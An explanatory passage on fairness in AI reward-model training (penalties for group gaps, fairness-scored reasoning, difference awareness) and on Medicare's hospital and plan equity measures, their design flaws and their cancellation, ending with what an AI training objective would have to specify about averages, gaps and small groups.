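
### Building fairness into the reward

Choi and colleagues add a penalty when they train the reward model:

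training loss = error in predicting preferences + λ × excess difference between groups

The weight λ increases while the groups differ by more than the developers allow. The researchers trained three small models on PRISM, a collection of preferences that records who expressed them. They tried three fairness conditions and measured bias on BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer:

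| Model | Original bias | Equal across groups | Equal error rates | Equal within levels of an unrestricted attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy never fell by as much as two percentage points. But BBQ did not detect the deterioration in Demir and colleagues' model, so these gains may not carry over to open-ended answers. When the new reward models chose the best of ten answers, the average toxicity of Gemma's answers fell by more than half, but that of the other two models' answers fell by less than 10%.

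Choi and colleagues call the condition in the last column counterfactual fairness, although it does not compare a person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person in another group, as the definition by Kusner and colleagues does. The choice of unrestricted attribute can determine whether a reward model passes. Suppose a model gives the answer people prefer an average 80% chance of winning when the user has a degree and 60% otherwise, whatever the user's race. If 70% of racial group A and 30% of group B have degrees, the averages are 74% for A and 66% for B. The gap disappears among people with the same education, so the model passes if education is the unrestricted attribute. If the attribute is age instead, and each group has the same share of degree holders at every age, the 8-point gap remains and the model fails. Developers who use the method still have to decide whether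 lack of education is an acceptable reason for worse service.

Demir and colleagues keep the reward model unchanged but change how it is used to train the language model. One of their remedies penalises differences in the probability of each next word. It worked well on yes-or-no decisions, but longer answers still diverged. When asked what a female change-management executive does, the trained model described promoting gender inclusion as a central part of the job, which it did not do for a male executive.

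Another remedy averages an answer's scores under the two prompts, but this does not directly penalise a difference between the two scores. An answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

The most successful remedy compares the answers to both prompts under a single prompt:

gap under the female prompt = average reward of answers to the female prompt − average reward of answers to the male prompt, reworded to refer to a woman

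Training penalises the square of the reward gap under the female prompt and the square of the corresponding gap under the male prompt. Any constant that the reward model adds to the female prompt cancels out of the first gap. The AI judges rated this method highest, and it earned about the same reward as ordinary training.

Even so, every remedy only slowed the growth of bias. The language model started out even-handed but unhelpful, and became more biased as it became more helpful. The method also depends on the reward model's scores reflecting the differences that matter. If a patronising answer and a plain one receive the same reward, the measured gap is zero.

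### Scoring the reasoning

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, use a second model to judge whether reasoning is fair. They had GPT-4o-mini label 255,000 steps of reasoning as biased or unbiased, and trained a small model on the labels. To make a decision, a language model reasons through the case 32 times. The small model scores every step, and the final decision is a vote in which

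weight of a line of reasoning ∝ exp(average fairness score ÷ τ)

A smaller τ gives more weight to fairness. In one case from the COMPAS data on reoffending, reasoning that treated race as neutral scored 0.93, and reasoning that cited race as a risk factor scored 0.70. With τ at 0.2, the first gets about 3.2 times the weight of the second.

A scoring model trained only on BBQ questions narrowed gaps between groups on three tasks. The gap in false alarms between Black and white defendants shrank by 25–75%, depending on the setting, without a loss of accuracy. Gaps shrank by up to 40% in the moderation of online comments, and the gap between men and women shrank by more than 20% when the system inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

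GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 75% of steps, while people agreed with one another on 88%. It sometimes labelled a step as biased merely because the step mentioned a group. The trained model made a similar mistake when it gave almost the same score to two lines of reasoning about one Black defendant. The first, which mentioned a racial statistic but based the verdict on other facts, scored 0.744, and the second, which used race in the verdict, scored 0.745.

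Reasoning that never mentions race can still carry racial differences into a decision. For example, heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods can add to residents' prior charges, which seem like neutral evidence. Hall and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's written explanation often does not match how it reached its answer. Penalising mentions of race may therefore change the explanation more than the decision.

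### When equal treatment is wrong

Such a penalty could also discourage useful reasoning. The bowel cancer data suggest that a blank family history is less reassuring for a Black patient, and a medical assistant would be right to point this out. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness sometimes requires models to distinguish between groups. Their examples include compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men but not women, and calling someone a terrorist, which may do more harm to a Muslim person than to a girl.

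Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios and tested ten models. One score measures whether a model recognises when to treat groups differently, and another measures whether it can distinguish those cases from ones that call for equal treatment. A model that always ignores group membership does badly on the first score. They found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising relevant differences.

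Test questions can be about facts, such as who can be drafted, or about values. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses only the value questions, because a model may fail a factual one by not knowing the fact. But the correct answers to value questions, including some about affirmative action, depend on moral views that people dispute.

Salary advice shows why the facts alone don't settle how to treat people. If employers tend to offer women less, an adviser could help a woman by telling her to check the published pay range and be ready to refuse a low first offer. The adviser could also use the same fact as a reason to tell her to ask for less. A rule that required identical advice for men and women would prevent both.

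Demir and colleagues try to separate such cases by labelling each pair of prompts. They label 1,737 pairs as calling for the same answer and 379 as pairs in which race or gender should change it, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers. Another 466, including requests for advice before a blind date, could reasonably go either way. An AI model assigned the labels using a policy written with domain experts, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels involve contestable value judgements.

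They then trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the remedies only to pairs that called for the same answer. The judges found that the model still made good use of race and gender where they mattered. But on multiple-choice questions that required different treatment, the remedy that had worked best before gave fewer correct answers than ordinary training. It also left the gap in yes-or-no decisions as large as ordinary training did.

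## Can separate measures keep the comparison fair and the gap visible?

Jha wanted different readmission figures for different purposes, and the National Quality Forum's 2014 panel wanted results for each social group alongside any adjusted score. With separate figures, a regulator could allow for patients' poverty when judging a hospital without hiding how those patients fare. But someone has to measure the gap between groups at each hospital and decide whether to tie any money to it.

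### A poverty gap for each hospital

An ordinary adjusted score uses one poverty coefficient for the whole country. Lloren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring hospital‐specific disparities by dual eligibility and race to reduce health inequities*, gave each hospital its own:

log odds of readmission = α_h + βX_ih + (γ + ε_h)Z_ih

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier readmission model, except that γ is now the average poverty gap within hospitals and ε_h is how far hospital h's gap departs from that average. The model also includes each hospital's share of poor patients, which keeps differences between hospitals out of γ. To give the public a figure it can understand, the researchers predict the chance of readmission for two average patients at the hospital, one poor and one not, and take the difference.

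The published gap includes both γ and ε_h, so a failing that all hospitals share stays visible. In the earlier example of neglect at every hospital, all the adjusted scores were zero, but this measure would show a 10-point gap at each hospital. It would not show how much of the gap comes from neglect. Lloren and colleagues adjust for illness and assume that hospitals can do something about every other cause.

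The measure doesn't detect hospitals that are bad for everyone. If a quarter of poor patients and a quarter of other patients return, the gap is zero. A hospital could also narrow its gap by treating better-off patients worse. Lloren and colleagues therefore want hospitals' overall quality published beside the gap, along with a comparison of how poor patients fare at different hospitals.

They tried the model on Medicare admissions from 2012 to 2015, using dual eligibility as the marker of poverty:

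| Condition | Gap before adjustment | Median gap within hospitals, adjusted for illness | Range across hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 5.7 points | 1.1 points | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Heart failure | 4.0 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 to 2.2 |
| Pneumonia | 3.1 points | 0.6 points | −1.1 to 3.6 |

The median gap between Black and white patients was 1.0 point for heart attack, 0.7 for heart failure and 1.9 for pneumonia. The paper's abstract describes the gap as varying "substantially across hospitals". The variation was statistically significant for pneumonia but not for heart failure, where the data are consistent with the same gap at every hospital.

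Hospitals with wide poverty gaps tended to have high overall readmission rates for heart failure and pneumonia (correlations of 0.47 and 0.44), but the two measures were almost unrelated for heart attack. A hospital's overall rate therefore doesn't reliably indicate the size of its gap.

### How much do communities explain?

Some hospitals may have wide gaps because their poor patients live in more disadvantaged places. Silvestri, Goutos and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Factors Associated With Disparities in Hospital Readmission Rates Among US Adults*, using admissions from 2014 to 2017. They adjusted for each state's Medicaid rules, the local supply of primary care, and ten features of the patient's postcode area, including its economic status, vacant housing and access to cars.

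| Condition | Median gap | Median gap after adding community factors |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.00 point | 0.87 points |
| Heart failure | 0.82 points | 0.67 points |
| Pneumonia | 0.53 points | 0.42 points |

Community factors accounted for between an eighth and a fifth of the typical gap and almost none of the differences between hospitals. Hospitals' gaps before and after the change correlated at 0.98 or more. Unlike Lloren and colleagues, Silvestri and colleagues found significant variation for all three conditions. The two teams share members and used nearly the same method, so their results probably differ because they studied different years and hospitals.

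Silvestri and colleagues conclude that hospitals should improve the care they give poor patients at discharge. That may be good advice, but hospitals do not cause all of the remaining gap. Silvestri and colleagues had only neighbourhood averages, and Barnett and colleagues' results suggest that these can miss much about individual patients.

In 2018, CMS began sending hospitals confidential reports of these gaps. Managers can use the reports to look for problems, but patients choosing a hospital cannot see them.

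### Too few patients in each group

Lloren and colleagues considered requiring at least 25 patients per hospital, including at least 12 poor patients and 12 others, before a hospital's results could be published. Only 1,528 of 4,220 hospitals met this minimum for heart attack, compared with 3,778 of 4,692 for pneumonia.

Even that minimum of 12 patients is very low. If the true readmission rate is 20%, the rate among 12 patients will typically be off by about 12 percentage points by chance. To distinguish a one-point gap from zero by simple comparison, a hospital would need more than 12,000 patients in each group. The average hospital in the study had about 315 pneumonia admissions in three years, counting poor patients and others together.

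The model handles this by pulling small hospitals' gaps towards the national average. This prevents false alarms, but it also makes a small hospital that neglects its poor patients look ordinary. Lloren and colleagues were statistically confident of a poverty gap at no hospitals for heart attack, one for heart failure and seven for pneumonia. They suggest pooling conditions, which would give steadier figures but make it harder to see which condition has the gap. Figures this uncertain can justify an internal investigation but are a weak basis for a penalty.

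### Bonus points for hospitals

CMS also tried paying for good results. Its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing program raises or cuts hospitals' payments according to a score covering clinical outcomes, patient experience, safety and efficiency. In August 2023 CMS adopted the Health Equity Adjustment, which CMS (2023) presented as a reward for hospitals that treat many dually eligible patients and provide excellent care. The formula was

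bonus points = performance points × underserved multiplier, up to a maximum of 10

Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Performance scoring under the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program*, a hospital would get 4 performance points in each of the four areas for ranking in the top third of hospitals, 2 for the middle third and none for the bottom third. The multiplier rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped logistic curve as the share of inpatients who are dually eligible increases. According to CMS, quoted in Medisolv's *What is the CMS Health Equity Adjustment Bonus?*, hospitals with shares of 59% and 61% would get nearly the same points. A smooth curve avoids the sudden change of benchmark that hospitals face when they move between peer groups.

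Take a hospital that scores 40 out of 100 before any bonus and has a multiplier of 0.8. It ranks in the top third for patient experience and safety, the middle third for clinical outcomes and the bottom third for efficiency:

performance points = 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 10

bonus points = 10 × 0.8 = 8

total score = 40 + 8 = 48 out of 110

An equally good hospital with few poor patients and a multiplier of 0.1 would get 1 bonus point, for a total of 41. CMS proposed in the Federal Register (2023) to base payment on the score divided by 110 instead of 100. The first hospital's fraction would rise from 0.40 to 0.44 and the second's would fall from 0.40 to 0.37, before CMS rescales payments to fit its budget.

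An adjusted score makes the same allowance for a poor patient whether the hospital treats that patient well or badly. The bonus, by contrast, gives nothing to a hospital in the bottom third in every area, however poor its patients are. It also rewards improvement more at hospitals with more poor patients. Moving up from one third to the next in a single area would earn the first hospital another 1.6 points but the second only 0.2. The bonus leaves the quality measures unchanged, so it does not lower the results expected for poor patients.

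The design had weaknesses, though. Performance points depended on all patients, so a hospital could earn a bonus through good results for better-off patients while its poor patients did badly. A hospital that ranked low because its patients had nowhere to live would get no help, although adjustment is supposed to protect such hospitals. The cap also removed some of the incentive at the top, because a hospital with a multiplier of 0.8 reaches 10 bonus points before it is in the top third in every area.

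*Health Equity Adjustment and Hospital Performance in the Medicare Value-Based Purchasing Program* (Liu, Sandhu and colleagues, 2024) applied the formula to 2,676 hospitals' results for fiscal 2021. Of the 1,206 hospitals with penalties, 119 would have received bonuses, and 102 of the 1,470 with bonuses would have received penalties. Payments would have risen at 84% of safety-net hospitals and 36% of others. The average safety-net hospital would have gained only about $42,000, and the researchers were unsure whether such sums would improve care.

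### An index for private plans

CMS gives private Medicare Advantage plans star ratings, which determine their quality bonuses. The Health Equity Index, which CMS also adopted in 2023, would have added to these ratings. It was a more direct reward than the hospital bonus because it counted only the results of enrollees who were disabled, dually eligible or receiving a low-income subsidy. On each quality measure m, a plan would score p = 1 if its results for these enrollees were in the top third of plans, 0 for the middle third and −1 for the bottom third. With w as the measure's weight,

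index = Σ w_m p_m ÷ Σ w_m

A plan with a positive index would have gained 0.4 stars times its index if its share of such enrollees was at least the median, and half as much if its share was between half the median and the median. With three equally weighted measures, a plan in the top third on two and the bottom third on the other would have had an index of 0.33 and could have gained 0.13 stars.

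A plan could not earn this reward by serving its better-off enrollees well. But the index ranked plans against one another, as the hospital bonus ranked hospitals. If every plan's results for disadvantaged enrollees fell by 10 points, no plan's index would change. Detecting a failing that all plans share requires a fixed target.

### Why CMS cancelled both

Neither reward ever affected a payment. CMS removed the hospital adjustment from the fiscal 2026 program, the first in which it would have counted, according to MHA's *CMS Releases FY 2026 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*. The Health Management Academy's *Washington Update* described the proposal as following Executive Order 14192 on deregulation.

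The plan index was due to start with the 2027 star ratings, according to Becker's *CMS finalizes 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D rule*. CMS announced in its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule*, issued on April 2, 2026, that it would not implement the index. It kept an older reward for consistently high performance across all enrollees, which the index was supposed to replace.

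PQA's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026) summarises CMS's argument. After reviewing the index under the deregulation order, CMS preferred to reward better care, outcomes and patient experience in general over improvement among particular populations. It added that plans' ordinary scores would still rise if they did better for disadvantaged enrollees.

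Critics replied that plans could improve on average while neglecting those enrollees. One asked CMS to replace the index with separate results for poor enrollees or extra weight for them. Others objected that plans had already spent money preparing, and several wanted CMS to give each plan the better of the two rewards for a year or more. CMS refused, saying it expected plans to invest in care for everyone "regardless of the Star Ratings". It also said the change was not retroactive, since it would not alter any rating already calculated.

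Disadvantaged enrollees do count towards the ordinary scores, as CMS says, but only in proportion to their numbers. If they are a fifth of a plan's enrollees, raising their results by 10 points lifts the average by 2. Raising everyone else's by 2.5 points does the same and may be cheaper. The average would also rise by 2 points if other enrollees gained 5 and disadvantaged ones lost 10. And if CMS could rely on plans to invest regardless of their ratings, it would have little reason to pay bonuses for ratings.

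The decision also had a financial cost. RISE's *Strategic recommendations for the 2026 CMS Final Rule* cites earlier estimates that the index would save Medicare more than $5 billion over ten years by replacing the older reward. HealthLeaders puts the cost of the whole star-rating overhaul, which also drops 11 measures, at $18.6 billion in payments to insurers over about ten years.

CMS cut back on measurement as well as rewards. In the April 2026 rule, it stopped requiring the committees that oversee plans' limits on care to carry out and publish yearly equity analyses. In the fiscal 2026 hospital rule, it dropped measures of whether hospitals screen patients for social needs. Such screening could have given analysts the records of individual patients' circumstances they need to separate the effects of bad housing from those of bad care.

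### When people combine the numbers anyway

Suppose hospital C readmits 25% of its poor patients and 25% of its other patients, while hospital D readmits 21% and 18%. A poor patient is better off at D, even though D has a gap of three percentage points and C has none. Anyone who judges the hospitals by the gap alone will wrongly choose C.

Agencies also combine figures. From the 2029 star ratings, CMS will score plans on the share of enrollees they screen for depression and the share of positive cases they follow up. It will publish the two rates separately but average them for the rating, to limit the number of measures on its comparison website. Commenters warned that plans that screen fewer people may find follow-up easier. CMS replied that screening fewer people would lower a plan's screening rate.

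That reply is only partly reassuring. A plan that screens 80% of enrollees and follows up 60% of positive cases averages 70%, and so does a plan that screens 40% and follows up every positive case. If the people screened are typical and the test is accurate, the first plan follows up 48 of every 100 people with depression and the second follows up 40, a difference that multiplying the rates would have shown.

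### What an AI system's objective would have to specify

Developers who train an AI system face the same problem, because a training algorithm needs a way to rank results. If one version of the system has a higher average and another has a smaller gap, developers can't tell from the separate numbers alone which version to prefer.

The earlier tutoring example shows how much can depend on the choice. Groups A and B start at 80 and 60, and each of ten hours of help raises A by two points or B by one. Suppose developers combine the average with a target of 70 for group B:

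reward = average result − λ × points by which B falls short of 70

Giving every hour to A scores 80 − 10λ, and giving every hour to B scores 75. The system therefore gives every hour to A when λ is 0.4 and to B when λ is 0.6. Developers who set λ without much thought are still deciding who gets help, even if they report both numbers.

Developers could instead maximise the average while requiring B to reach a minimum. With a minimum of 65, the system would split the hours equally. But B cannot reach 75, so developers would also have to specify what the system should do when it cannot meet the minimum.

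A multi-part objective also needs outcomes that developers can compare between groups, which rules out scores from a reward model trained on pairwise choices. Exam results would be better, as long as they mean the same thing for both groups.

Developers must also decide how to treat small groups. Suppose two groups do equally well, but one has so few members that the measured gap is typically off by 5 points. A penalty that applies whenever the smaller group appears to be behind would then average about 2 points. Pulling the smaller group's estimate towards the overall average would reduce these false penalties, but it could also hide a real gap, as it can at a small hospital.

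Finally, developers have to say which measures the system trains on and which they only monitor. The distinction is hard to maintain if they use the monitored gap to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true gap of 2 points, and each measurement is typically off by 1 point. The version with the smallest measured gap will show a gap of about 0.1 points on average, by luck. To find out whether the chosen version treats the groups more equally, developers would need to test it again on new data.
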